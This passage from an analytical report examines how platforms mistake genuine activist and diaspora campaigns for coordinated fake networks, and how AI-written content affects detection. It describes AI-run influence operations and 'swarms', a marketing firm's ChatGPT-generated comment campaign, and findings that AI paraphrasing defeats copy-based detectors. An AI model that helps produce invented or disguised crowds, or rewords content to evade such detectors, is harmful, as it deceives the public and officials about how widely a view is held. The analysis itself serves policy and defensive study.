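| No Kings, 2026 | Bursts of automated reading | One account, for about four hours | Reading resembled bot traffic | Security system |

Washington is the only certain failure of CIB enforcement in the table, and Facebook would dispute even that. In the two cases where the company mistook volume for automation, no human investigator seems to have examined the campaign before the company took it down. A clearer definition of CIB might have saved the Washington event, but it would not have helped No Kings, the Indian farmers or the Albanians, because nobody applied the definition to them.

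If the tenants' union gets five hundred people to post the same ten texts within an hour, Meta's investigators, who remove a few dozen networks a year, may never notice. The posts are much more likely to trip a spam filter, and a landlord who knows how to file a copyright complaint could do more damage than any coordination detector.

These labels are a little uncertain because they rest mainly on what the companies chose to say. Meta's explanation for No Kings changed overnight, from the rate of posting to the rate of reading. The case would have been labeled spam if Stone had said nothing more after Saturday. In the Tunisia case, "technical error" could mean almost anything.

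### Why there are more cases than anyone knows

Most of these cases became public because the victims were well known or well organized. No Kings could draw on journalists, five senators and the attorneys general of 14 states. *AG Rayfield Calls on Meta to Protect Legitimate Political Activity* (Nguyen, 2026) describes their demands. A local group that lost its page for the same four hours might get a message from Meta the next day, or might find the page restored and know only that a login had failed.

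Suppose companies wrongly suspend 200 campaigns in a year, 10 national and 190 local. If reporters hear of half the national cases and one in 50 of the local ones, the public will know of about nine of the 200. More than half of those nine will be national, although national campaigns are only one in 20 of those suspended. These numbers are invented, but the known cases are likely to be skewed in this direction, and people who study them will tend to recommend remedies that suit large organizations, such as cross-check.

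Victims often can't say what kind of mistake they have suffered. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), published by the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that Meta suspends organizations and individuals without giving a clear reason, and that queer and progressive accounts are often among them, which is why critics accuse the company of censorship. Someone who doesn't know which rule she is accused of breaking will find it hard to appeal, let alone to show a reporter that an enforcement system made a mistake. A pseudonymous tenant has another reason to stay quiet, because she may have to reveal her identity to prove that she is a real person.

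Companies also hold the figures that would answer this question. Meta's threat reports leave out reversals, and the Oversight Board complains that the company publishes how many accounts it removes but no measure that shows the gaps in its enforcement. Smaller restrictions are even harder to count. A list of removed accounts would not include an Albanian journalist who can post but not broadcast live, or a hashtag that stops loading for an afternoon.

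Some removals of genuine campaigns are also missing from error reports because the company stands by them. In October 2025, Meta took down a Facebook page called "ICE Sighting-Chicagoland," which reported sightings of immigration agents, after the US Justice Department asked it to. People who think the page was legitimate will call the removal wrongful, but Meta removed it deliberately, so no error report would include it.

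There is some bias the other way, since people who run fake networks also claim to be genuine, and reporters can't always check. A few owners of the 559 Pages may have done this. But these false claims probably don't offset the mistaken removals nobody hears about, because a contractor with 500 invented tenants has good reason to avoid reporters.

No Kings was probably not the only campaign affected. If Meta's system suspended its account because a Claude tool was reading posts in bursts, it presumably also suspended other accounts that used similar tools that weekend, and some of those may have belonged to campaigns. The 14 attorneys general asked Meta whether the error had affected other legitimate election accounts, and gave it until October 29 to answer. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, mentions one other case, in which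 Meta restricted the page of a candidate for the US Senate in Florida that fall and also blamed its systems.

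## Why are diaspora networks mistaken for foreign operations?

Emigrants who campaign about the country they left can look like a foreign operation without doing anything wrong. Suppose 500 emigrants in Toronto, Berlin and Washington want the government of their home country to release a jailed journalist. They post the same ten texts in the same hour, and many use pseudonyms because their parents still live under that government. A contractor working for a rival state could post the same texts from abroad through 500 accounts of his own.

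Living abroad doesn't by itself count as foreign interference under Meta's rules, so telling a diaspora network from a contractor's operation depends on whether the accounts are under common control and use false identities. Common control may not help much, because emigrants who share a toolkit can look centrally controlled from outside. A lot therefore depends on whether the identities are false, which is harder to judge when people use pseudonyms.

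An emigrant hiding from a security service may have to change more than her name, because the service could recognize her from her hometown, her profession and the year she left. She might invent all three, use someone else's picture and connect through a VPN, which makes her traffic appear to come from another place. Invented careers and stolen photographs are strong evidence that an account is run by a contractor for a foreign operation, but an honest emigrant may have a reason to use them too.

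### Taking a grievance abroad

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described what they called the boomerang pattern. When a government ignores or silences its critics, the critics look for allies in other countries. Those allies press their own governments and international organizations, which then press the first government.

This pattern explains much of what looks odd about these campaigns. The campaigners write in English or French and address senators and UN officials who hold no office in the country concerned. They tend to become active abroad just after a crackdown at home. An analyst who expects a genuine movement to talk mainly to compatriots would find this suspicious.

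Keck and Sikkink also stressed that such networks depend on credible information, since they usually have little other power. This suggests that spreading a false report would hurt an open campaign more than a covert one, which can start again under new names. Their theory explains why people seek pressure from abroad, but it doesn't show whether a given campaign is honest. A state that wants to damage a rival can copy the pattern, and the networks they studied formed before social media made copying easy.

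### The Tigray war on Twitter

On November 4, 2020, war broke out in Tigray, a region of northern Ethiopia, between the federal government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the region's ruling party. The government cut Tigray's phone and internet connections the same day. Lwam Gidey, an undergraduate in the United States, could not reach her family there. Two days later she and her sister launched a website, Stand With Tigray, with ready-made tweets for supporters to copy, according to Media Manipulation Casebook's *Dueling Information Campaigns* (2021). Government supporters soon had similar sites.

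A click-to-tweet site lets visitors post a prepared text from their own accounts by pressing a button. DFRLab's *Ethiopian diaspora groups organize click-to-tweet Tigray campaigns amid information scarcity* (2021) identifies five prominent sites, some supporting the Ethiopian government and others opposing the war in Tigray. Ethiopian emigrants in the United States ran all five.

On February 26, 2021, Amnesty International reported that Eritrean troops, allied with the Ethiopian government, had killed hundreds of civilians in the city of Axum. Both sides tweeted about the report that day.

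| | Spreading the report | Attacking the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts | 5,850 | 945 |
| Original tweets | Nearly 90,000 | 12,430 |
| Tweets per account | About 15 | About 13 |
| Accounts opened since about the start of the war | 66 percent | About 46 percent |

A detector that relied on these measures would have rated both campaigns suspicious, and the one about the massacre more so. Many of the new accounts on both sides were blank. An ordinary explanation is that Ethiopians mostly used Facebook, and many joined Twitter only to take part. Stand With Tigray told DFRLab that most people who used its texts "don't have an understanding of what Twitter even is."

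DFRLab found no sign of automation on either side and concluded that real people appeared to run the accounts. *In Ethiopia's digital battle over the Tigray region, facts are casualties* (Drew and Wilmot, 2021) reached a similar conclusion from more than 500,000 tweets. In one case, more than 150 new accounts copied a text addressed to Norway's foreign ministry, the Red Cross, the International Criminal Court and the UN. These accounts would form a dense cluster in a coordination network, but Drew and Wilmot judged that most of Stand With Tigray's output was ordinary activism.

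Ethiopia's Information Network Security Agency claimed that the TPLF was producing more than 20,000 tweets containing disinformation a day, but Drew and Wilmot's data did not support this. In June 2021, Facebook removed a network of inauthentic accounts, Pages and Groups that it linked to the same agency. The network posted mainly in Amharic to promote the prime minister's party, and Facebook found that it did not focus directly on the war.

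The researchers' evidence suggests that people rather than bots posted the tweets, but it is weaker on whether the 3,842 new accounts behind #AxumMassacre belonged to 3,842 different people. If some volunteers had run three accounts each, the tweets would have looked much the same. Interviews with organizers and users make large-scale fabrication unlikely, but they can't rule out that some people ran extra accounts.

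Media Manipulation Casebook also found invented experts in both campaigns, though they played a larger part in the pro-government networks. One pro-government account, "George Bolton UN", claimed to belong to a former UN official, and several state-affiliated outlets repeated its tweets. It would have been reasonable to remove the fake accounts, but removing everyone who shared their hashtags would have silenced thousands of people who were trying to draw attention to a war.

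Not all the emigrants were independent. Some who tweeted about Tigray belonged to the TPLF, others supported it, and others said they had no party. Several Eritrean accounts that joined the pro-government side belonged to people with links to Eritrea's ruling party or its youth wing abroad. A party member who posts from Frankfurt under her own name doesn't deceive anyone about who she is, but readers would probably want to know if the party paid her.

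A genuine campaign can still do harm. Both sides in the Tigray war spread false reports, including a rumor from the Tigrayan side that government forces had bombed a dam. *Hashtags, hatetags and social media campaigns in Ethiopia's Tigray conflict* (Orgeret, Mutsvairo and colleagues, 2025) examines how Twitter amplified violent and divisive language during the war.

Twitter seems to have started suspending more of the campaigners in February and March 2021, for pasting campaign texts or tweeting too often. The evidence comes from interviews, discussions on Twitter and a Stand With Tigray video about why accounts get suspended. Twitter did not directly answer when researchers asked whether its approach had changed. Both sides were also reporting each other's accounts in bulk, so it's hard to know how many suspensions came from the copied texts and how many from opponents' complaints.

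The case of an interpreter in Boston shows why a participant might prefer a pseudonym. He took part in a clearly labeled video in which volunteers read dramatized testimony from the war. Ethiopian state-affiliated media then accused him of posing as a priest as a witness for Amnesty, which had never spoken to him. Leaked documents show that officials told the foreign ministry to explore having him arrested and tried for crimes against the state.

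### Chinese rights defenders on X

X blocks or suspends some emigrants without saying why, so it is hard to tell whether it mistook them for a foreign operation. The fullest account of how this affects Chinese dissidents is Human Rights in China's *Evaluating X* (2025). Chinese students and scientists living abroad founded the organization in 1989.

The assessment follows a method called CLARITI, which lets the people a company affects examine its human rights record. The assessors interview those people, review the company's legal duties and policies, score each harm by its severity and how well the company is handling it, and then make recommendations. Human Rights in China consulted 20 activists, lawyers, journalists, students and members of grassroots groups, and interviewed a former Twitter employee. Ten of the 20 lived in mainland China and reached X through VPNs, and the rest lived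 abroad.

Interviewees described suspensions that lasted from hours to months. X gave suspended users no explanation, and they often could not get their accounts back. According to the assessment, in November 2024 X also limited the visibility of one of the best-known Chinese accounts, which has 1.8 million followers. Some people suspected that X was complying with a Chinese government request, because the restriction came two years after the White Paper protests, in which demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper. The assessment offers no evidence of such a request, and X denies that it secretly hides accounts.

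The interviewees also lost accounts to attackers. In August 2024, an account called "Help X" messaged Xiang Li, an activist in the United States, and threatened to suspend her within 24 hours for a copyright violation. She followed the link in the message and entered her details, and the attackers took over her account. She recovered it through X's support staff and warned her followers. The trick probably worked on experienced activists partly because they expected X to suspend them without much warning.

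For these users, losing an account can mean losing touch with a whole network. Chinese platforms such as WeChat and Weibo are heavily censored and surveilled, and Mastodon and Bluesky have few Chinese users. Human Rights in China warns that people who repeatedly lose their accounts will find it very hard to keep organizing. An emigrant can open a new account, but her readers in China have to find it through a VPN, and they may reasonably wonder whether it's hers.

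The assessment is better evidence of how suspensions harm users than of how often they happen, because it gives no count. It also doesn't tie any suspension to a rule on coordination. It attributes the suspensions to excessive reliance on AI, but a suspended user normally can't see whether a person or a program made the decision. The interviewees are prominent activists whom the organization chose, so their experience may not be typical.

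Detectors may still misjudge Chinese dissidents, who use VPNs and pseudonyms, tend to post about the same anniversaries on the same day, and share X with the hundreds of thousands of Chinese-language accounts that *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* counted as coordinated. If most similar accounts in a language are spam, a detector can be right about most accounts and still remove a large share of the genuine ones.

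Less enforcement would not solve the problem, because fake accounts also target dissidents. Dissidents complain of harassment, impersonation and "verified" check marks that anyone can buy. The former employee said that Twitter's Trust and Safety team used to counter Chinese attempts to silence activists, but lost most of its members after Elon Musk bought the company. Human Rights in China wants more human moderators who are based outside China and know the language and politics. It also wants X to check who owns a verified account, with safeguards that account for China's real-name laws. Such a check could clear an emigrant of suspicion, but it would also create a record of her identity that her government would want.

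### X's location labels

In November 2025, X added an "About this account" panel to user profiles. It shows the country or region where X thinks the owner is, based on the internet addresses the account uses. It also lists any username changes and sometimes includes a warning that a VPN may have affected the location. The labels quickly exposed some apparent impostors. One account that called itself a "Patriot Voice for We The People" was in Eastern Europe, according to Michigan Public's *X's new location feature sparks controversy, but is the data reliable?* (2025).

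Some of the labels were also wrong. Three NBC journalists found that X had placed them in countries they had recently visited, and Fortune (2025) reported that X had placed the American author Hank Green in Japan. X soon withdrew information about where people had created their accounts. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, admitted that this information was "not 100% for old accounts," according to Axios (2025). He promised an upgrade that would raise accuracy to nearly 99.99 percent.

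These mistakes can discredit people who are telling the truth. Israel's government used the labels to denounce "fake 'Gazan' accounts," apparently including one whose label listed a British app store. The owner responded with a video of himself among tents in Gaza and said he had left the territory only once, to study in London in 2012. The label may have been accurate about the app store, but it didn't show where he was. Emerson Brooking of the Digital Forensic Research Lab feared people would use the labels to dismiss any account they disagreed with.

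Emigrants would still face this difficulty if location labels were more accurate, because a label can show that someone is abroad but not whether she ever lived in the country she writes about. An Iranian exile in Toronto who lists Tehran as her location would be correctly labeled as being in Canada, and so would an impostor in Toronto who had never been to Tehran.

Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, studied 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States. X's location labels placed half of them there and half elsewhere. Before the labels appeared, the mismatched accounts posted more scam-related, cryptocurrency and misleading content than the others, but did not lean further to the left or right. Afterward they posted about 13 percent less than the comparison group's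 trend would predict. The drop was 29 percent for accounts in Africa and 24 percent for those in Asia, but there was no detectable drop for those in Europe.

Chuai and colleagues take this as a sign that many of the users had been lying, since an American is more likely to have moved to Europe than to Africa or Asia. But some people may have posted less because the labels frightened them. An emigrant visiting her family in a repressive home country has good reason to post less once X shows where she is. The study did not measure people's reasons, and it covered only accounts that claimed to be in the United States, so it excludes exiles who list their home country but post from elsewhere.

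X later suspended 3 percent of the mismatched accounts and 0.3 percent of the others, so a mismatch seems to be some evidence of rule-breaking. Chuai and colleagues conclude that companies should treat a mismatch as a reason to look more closely, not to punish, because travel, relocation, VPNs and errors can all cause one.

The labels can also put people in danger. X shows the country by default and lets users switch to a broader region, but there seemed to be no way to hide the location completely, according to *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Showing only a region might protect someone exiled in a large country, but perhaps not someone with only a few dozen compatriots there. Human Rights Watch warned that the labels could help governments pursue critics abroad, and asked X to switch the feature off or let people opt out.

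### States that pose as emigrants

Companies also have good reason to be suspicious, because covert operators do invent emigrants. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes an operation against Azerbaijan that had run since 2022 and used 727 accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Some of the fake accounts posed as Azerbaijani emigrants living in Moscow, wrote in Russian, and listed relationship statuses, schools and professions. The operators used the network to comment under posts by the BBC and Radio Liberty, and about 34,000 accounts followed it on Instagram.

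Meta's full report lists the operation under Iran but attributes it to Azerbaijani individuals in Iran and Germany. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a summary that appeared eight days later, instead describes the operation as "targeting Azerbaijanis in Iran and Germany," which makes the same group the victims rather than the operators. The full report is more detailed and probably correct. Someone who read only the summary could conclude that Azerbaijanis in Germany needed protection from the network, while someone who read only the full report might grow suspicious of them.

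Meta's evidence that the personas were false is convincing, because few real exiles need hundreds of detailed identities. Its other evidence is weaker. Meta reports that the network wanted to destabilize Azerbaijan, promote Iran's regional interests and undermine Western influence, but Azerbaijan's government might describe exiled critics in similar terms. Meta published no evidence that the Iranian state had directed or paid for the work. If a few Azerbaijanis in Germany had argued the same things through one account each, they would have been ordinary emigrants, even if Meta disliked their opinions.

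Governments can also use real emigrants. They can pay a community leader to post what they want, or threaten an emigrant's relatives until she does. Either person's account would pass any test of identity, and other emigrants would recognize its owner as one of their own. An investigator would need evidence of the payment or the threat, which a company can rarely see.

### Which signals could help

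| Signal | Why genuine emigrants may show it | Why an operation may show it | Can it separate them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posting from abroad | They live there | The operators work there | No |
| A VPN or a hidden location | Fear of their government | Concealment | No |
| New or blank accounts | They joined because of a crisis | The operators have just set them up | Not alone |
| Shared texts that tag foreign officials | Toolkits and the boomerang pattern | One writer serves many accounts | No |
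| Agreement with a foreign state | Shared politics | The state is the client | No |
| An invented life story | Fear of recognition | The persona belongs to nobody | Only if many accounts share an operator |
| Many accounts on the same devices | A relative or volunteer set them up | A few people run the network | Often |
| Organizers who answer questions and can be checked | They want support and allies | A front organization could imitate them | Often |
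| Family and community ties older than the campaign | They came from the same places | Hard to fake in large numbers | Often |

Suppose ten of every 100 networks that campaign about a country from abroad are covert. Learning that one of them operates from abroad leaves its chance of being covert at 10 percent, because all 100 do. Suppose also that eight of the ten covert networks run many accounts from a few shared devices, and that two of the 90 genuine ones do. A network that shares devices this way has an 80 percent chance of being covert. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company should investigate who runs the accounts rather than where they are.

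Even at 80 percent, one flagged network in five would be genuine, so someone should check each one before removing it. DFRLab looked up who had registered the click-to-tweet sites and wrote to the people running them. Companies could do the same, and ask a trusted outside group to confirm, without passing on names, that a sample of members exist. The check would need to allow for people who can't safely answer, including anyone inside a country that has cut the internet.

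Some genuine networks would still have to explain their activity. Stand With Tigray encouraged people who had never used Twitter to open accounts. If a student opened accounts for thirty older relatives on her phone, Twitter would see thirty new accounts posting the same text from one device. She would have to show that the thirty people exist and agreed to the posts.

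## Does using AI make a campaign inauthentic?

Campaigners can use AI to help them write, to read and publish posts for them, or to invent the people who seem to be posting. Inventing people is deceptive in itself, but the other two uses are deceptive only when the campaign seriously overstates how many people willingly support it or hides a sponsor who pays for the appearance of support.

### From a drafted post to an invented crowd

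A tenant who asks a chatbot to tidy up her post about the rent cap passes both tests, because her account still represents one person who wants the cap. She may seem a better writer than she is, but people have long had help with letters to officials. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, 2025) mostly warn about AI-run influence operations, but they suggest that AI tools could help people who lack the time or language skills to take part, as long as users disclose the tools and don't impersonate anyone.

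The union might also run an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own. According to Meta, the Claude tool behind the No Kings suspension was reading posts, which doesn't mislead anyone about a campaign's support. An agent that publishes on the union's own page is also fairly harmless, since readers know the page speaks for an organization. An agent that posts from members' accounts is harder to judge. If each member approves each post, the posts still show how many people agree. But if members handed over their passwords in March and the agent posts in June about a rent strike they have never considered, the posts overstate how many people support the strike, even though every account belongs to a real person.

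The contractor fails the first test if he invents 500 tenants and the second if he conceals his client, whether he uses AI or types every post himself.

*Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes a harder case, which it calls "cyborg propaganda." An app alerts 5,000 supporters, and each of them taps twice to publish an AI-written caption suited to their background and tone. The accounts belong to real, verified people, and no two posts are the same. The example is hypothetical, but the paper cites reporting on LogiVote, a commercial platform that already offers unique AI-written material.

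A campaign like this can pass both tests if the supporters mean what they post and the app's owner is public. But it still hides that the supporters were given their text, which is obvious when they use an ordinary toolkit. When fifty people post the same text, a council member can tell that somebody handed it out, and she can count the posts like signatures on a petition. If 500 tenants each post a different text that mentions their job and their street, she may think that each of them sat down to write to her, and so overestimate the effort they made. That seems less serious than inventing tenants, and the union could largely fix it by announcing that its app writes the drafts.

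### What the AI companies allow

OpenAI's rule on campaigning depends mainly on scale. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban using its products for political campaigning and lobbying. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaign staff may use ChatGPT for internal memos, research, and speeches that a person will deliver. Nobody may use it to mass-produce posts or emails, to decide which voter gets which message, or to run a campaign chatbot that talks to the public. Individualized messages are banned even if a person reviews them before they go out.

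An honest campaign can therefore break OpenAI's rule. If the rent cap went to a referendum, the union could not have ChatGPT write 500 versions of its post, even if it disclosed this to everyone. A council vote involves no candidate or ballot measure, but the ban on lobbying might apply. OpenAI's explanation does not define lobbying. It also gives no number for "scaled," so it is unclear whether ten posts for 500 members to copy would count.

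OpenAI's stated reason is to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. A limit on scale is also practical, because the company can enforce it without knowing whether the supporters exist. But it is hardest on groups that can't afford copywriters, since a rich campaign can pay people to write the 500 versions.

Anthropic used to ban all campaign and lobbying content. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that users had found the ban too broad for policy research, civic education and political writing. Since September 2025 the company has instead restricted deception, disruption and voter targeting. Its *Usage Policy* now forbids fake personas that mislead people about "how widely a view is held," and hiding who sponsors messages meant to influence the public or officials. These rules are similar to the two tests.

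Anthropic also forbids distributing content through "ostensibly independent" accounts to hide its common source. When 500 members copy the union's toolkit word for word, they don't hide where it came from. But the union might break the rule if it had Claude reword the toolkit 500 times so that nobody would notice the common source.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits deceptive actions, including misleading claims about democratic processes and false claims that a human alone created AI-generated content. It has no general ban on campaigning. The ban on deceptive actions easily covers the contractor, although the policy doesn't mention invented supporters.

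| Use of AI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A tenant drafts her own post | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The union generates 500 versions of a post for members | Banned in an election or referendum, unclear for a council vote | Allowed unless the aim is to hide the common source | Allowed unless someone deceptively claims that humans wrote them |
| The union's agent answers questions from the public | Banned in an election or referendum, unclear for a council vote | Allowed if it discloses that it is AI | Allowed unless it deceives people |
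| The contractor generates posts for 500 invented tenants | Banned | Banned | Banned as deception |

### How the companies find violations

All three companies combine automated systems with human review and let users appeal. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and user reports among its methods, but gives no error rates. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, stresses patterns of behavior over single exchanges with a model. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page says that repeated violations may lead to restrictions on a person's whole Google account.

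Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports tests of two models on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 percent of the time. In longer simulated conversations that imitated influence operations, the scores were 94 and 90 percent. These tests measure how the models respond to requests for help, not how often the separate systems that flag accounts are wrong.

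The nearest thing to an error rate is in Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026). Between July and December 2025, the company banned 1.45 million accounts, received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans, equal to 3.3 percent of appeals. If the same share of all bans were wrong, about 47,000 would have been mistakes. The true figure could be lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, or higher, if reviewers rejected some good appeals. Anthropic doesn't break the figures down by rule, so outsiders can't tell how many of the banned accounts belonged to campaigners.

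An AI company also sees what people ask for but often not the accounts that publish the result. Suppose a user asks for posts about rent by a nurse, a retired bus driver and a father of two. The user may be writing for a union whose members fit these descriptions, or may be a contractor making them up. A single request for varied posts can't settle the question, but other requests can. For example, the Data Center Bandwagon operators that OpenAI banned had asked for help hiding their coordination from Facebook.

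### A marketing firm in the Philippines

In June 2025 OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that it connected to Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines. OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) describes how the users had ChatGPT suggest themes for replies to political posts and then write comments in bulk, most of them no longer than ten words. The comments typically praised President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. or criticized Vice President Sara Duterte. In sales pitches written by ChatGPT, the users said the operation had created five TikTok channels to promote Marcos's agenda. Dozens of TikTok accounts posted the comments under the channels' videos.

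The operator was a domestic business, so a rule limited to foreign interference would have missed it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics without revealing the actors' true identity or intentions. This definition isn't limited to foreign interference.

Comm&Sense could argue that PR firms routinely write lines for a client's supporters, and that Marcos has plenty of real supporters. Inquirer's *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov't drive* (2025) reports that the TikTok accounts followed nobody and typically had no more than ten followers. That is suspicious but not conclusive, since many real people who joined Twitter during the Tigray war also had blank accounts. The sales pitches are better evidence, because in them the operators claimed to have created the channels.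 But OpenAI did not name the channels or a client, and the firm had not answered the newspaper by publication. If the firm invented the commenters, the campaign fails the test of numbers, and it fails the test of sponsorship if someone secretly paid. If the commenters were real supporters with scripts and a public sponsor, the label would be wrong, although the bulk comments might still break OpenAI's current rules.

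The operation posted thousands of comments, but those OpenAI found got fewer than ten replies, likes or shares each, and most got none. The Inquirer reported that several hundred of them were among the roughly 23,000 comments under one Facebook post by the broadcaster ABS-CBN. OpenAI believes the users tried several times to return after the ban. Even if OpenAI had kept them out, they would have lost only a writing tool, because OpenAI has no control over accounts on TikTok and Facebook.

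### Swarms of AI personas

Comm&Sense's users apparently directed each step themselves. By contrast, Schroeder and colleagues worry about "malicious AI swarms," in which AI agents have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in different words, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. They are most concerned that people treat many voices as independent evidence even when one operator controls them all.

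Much of this is a projection, as Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge. They note that one percent of users saw 70 percent of the Internet Research Agency's Twitter content in 2016, and that researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They expect AI to remove some of the limits of cost and speed that held back such human-run operations.

*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) reports simulations in which adding 80 opposing AI agents to a discussion raised the share of opinions against abortion by 12.5 percent and against capitalism by 33.2 percent. Real people may be harder to persuade than simulated ones, and they can stop reading. The paper also cites evidence that people recognize AI-written text only 50 to 52 percent of the time, so readers would have little chance of spotting such agents from single posts.

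*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of risks in Africa, distinguishes swarms from synthetic personas that humans direct and from human-led campaigns that merely use AI. It concludes that the components of swarms are emerging, but that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used. In spring 2026, Anthropic tested whether its latest models could run a simulated influence operation alone. With safeguards, the models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction.

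### When covert campaigns stop copying

For years, an operator who wanted many posts had to reuse the same texts, so detectors looked for copies. *TeleTwin* tested what happens when AI writes each post separately. The researchers added invented campaigns to real data from up to 195 Telegram channels, so they knew which channels a detector should find. A detector that looked for identical text found the copying campaigns perfectly. When AI reworded the posts, its AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.53, about the same as guessing.

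A detector that compared the meaning of posts did much better. It found every loud campaign, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. It did badly on quiet ones, where an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel.

When the detector's cutoff was lowered enough to catch 80 percent of the channels in one quiet campaign, it also wrongly flagged about 17 percent of genuine channels. The rate was 30 percent for genuine channels that *TeleTwin* classes as alternative geopolitics and 27 percent for those aligned with Iran, but only 2 percent for Palestinian and Arab channels and zero for Israeli ones. A detector based on shared wording made nearly the opposite mistake during the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel, when it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. Eight channels are too few for the exact rates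 to mean much, but the choice of detector clearly affects which side has more genuine accounts wrongly flagged.

These invented campaigns used new channels with two weeks of history, so a real operation might be easier or harder to find. Copying also continues. The Chinese-language accounts that *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* counted were posting matching texts this year.

But if covert operators do stop copying, a detector that relies on copies will keep flagging genuine campaigns that use toolkits and miss most covert ones. Suppose one campaign in ten is covert, 60 percent of genuine campaigns use a shared script, and the detector flags every shared script. If nine in ten covert campaigns also use one, 14 percent of the flagged campaigns are covert. If only one in ten covert campaigns does, that share falls below 2 percent. A shared script would then be evidence that a campaign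 is genuine, because genuine campaigns would use one six times as often.

The genuine campaigns that still get flagged would also tend to be those without AI tools, such as a tenants' union that emails its members ten texts to paste. Companies could instead rely more on private records, such as which accounts share a device. These don't depend on what anyone writes.

Recognizing AI-written text would not help these detectors, because the tenant who tidied up her post also used AI. Widespread AI drafting could even make honest people look coordinated. In one *TeleTwin* simulation, AI wrote the ordinary channels' posts as well. Those channels scored about 40 times higher for similarity of meaning than real channels, and every detector failed.

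### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Neither the wording of an account's posts nor its use of AI shows whether a person is behind it, so some researchers propose checking for the person directly. *Personhood credentials* (2024) describes the best-known design. An issuer, such as a government office or a company, checks that someone is a real person and has not already received a credential from it. That person can then prove to a website that they hold a credential without revealing who they are.

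A zero-knowledge proof uses cryptography to show that a statement is true, such as "I hold a valid credential", and reveals nothing else. Some systems add a code that stays the same whenever a user returns to one site but differs on every other site. The site can then limit each user to one verified account, and two sites can't compare codes to work out that the same person uses both. A tenant could verify her account and keep her pseudonym, while the contractor would need 500 people to lend him their credentials.

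Existing systems fall short of this design. *Clear Human Web* (2026) describes personhood credentials as a framework "without a deployment." Some websites already accept proof that a visitor is using a genuine device, but a contractor can pass that check by buying phones. One system scans people's irises to confirm that each person is unique, but they have to trust a private operator's equipment and can't replace their biometric data if it leaks. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study of how people would use these systems, treats iris scans as one way to get a credential.

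Pseudonymous campaigners would bear much of the burden of identity checks. An exile may have to enroll with an office of the government she fled, which could refuse her. Even a friendly issuer would know that she holds a credential, and a poorly designed system might let it learn where she uses it. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identification and that attackers can hijack verified accounts. They still consider stronger identity signals among the most promising defenses, and suggest letting verified users post without giving their names.

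A credential also doesn't show who paid for a post, whether the holder wrote it, or whether an agent is posting for her, all of which a council member would want to know. The supporters in the cyborg propaganda case would all pass a credential check. A contractor could rent credentials for his 500 tenants, which would cost $5,000 at $10 each. Requiring credentials would stop some operations and lead others to make hidden payments to real people, as Turning Point Action did with teenagers.

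How a site treats accounts without a credential therefore matters a great deal. If it hides their posts or treats them as probable bots, it silences real people who are afraid to enroll as well as the contractor's fake accounts. A site could instead let a campaign choose to show that at least 430 of its 500 accounts belong to different people, and draw no conclusion about the other 70. The council would learn roughly how many tenants were speaking without any landlord learning their names. The NAACP made a similar offer when it gave Alabama its membership total and withheld the list of members.

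## How should the two kinds of error be weighed?

A detector that spared every tenants' union would also spare many contractors, so a company has to decide how sure it must be before it removes a network. Decision theory gives a simple rule for this, but the rule depends on the harm from each kind of error, which is hard to estimate.

### How sure is sure enough?

Let p be the probability that a network is fake, given everything the company knows about it. Let C_FP be the cost of removing a genuine campaign (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of leaving a fake one up (a false negative). Correct decisions cost nothing. If the company removes the network, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it leaves the network up, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Removal is the better choice when

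p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the company should act when a network is more likely fake than not. If a wrongful removal is nine times worse than missing a fake network, the company should act only when the probability that the network is fake is above 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. The 18th-century English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, his ratio gives a threshold of about 0.91. But losing an account is much less serious than going to prison, so the ratio for accounts has to be justified separately.

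C_FN should include only the harm that a removal would prevent. Some operators that Meta and OpenAI removed soon came back or tried to. If a removal prevents only half the harm, the threshold for removal rises from 0.9 to about 0.95.

The rule also requires an actual probability, and a detector's score usually isn't one. A score of 0.9 may mean only that the network looks more suspicious than nine in ten others. The base rate and the kind of person the detector tends to misjudge also matter.

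### A million accounts

Suppose a site has a million accounts, and its detector flags three groups at different rates.

| Group | Accounts | Share flagged | Accounts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
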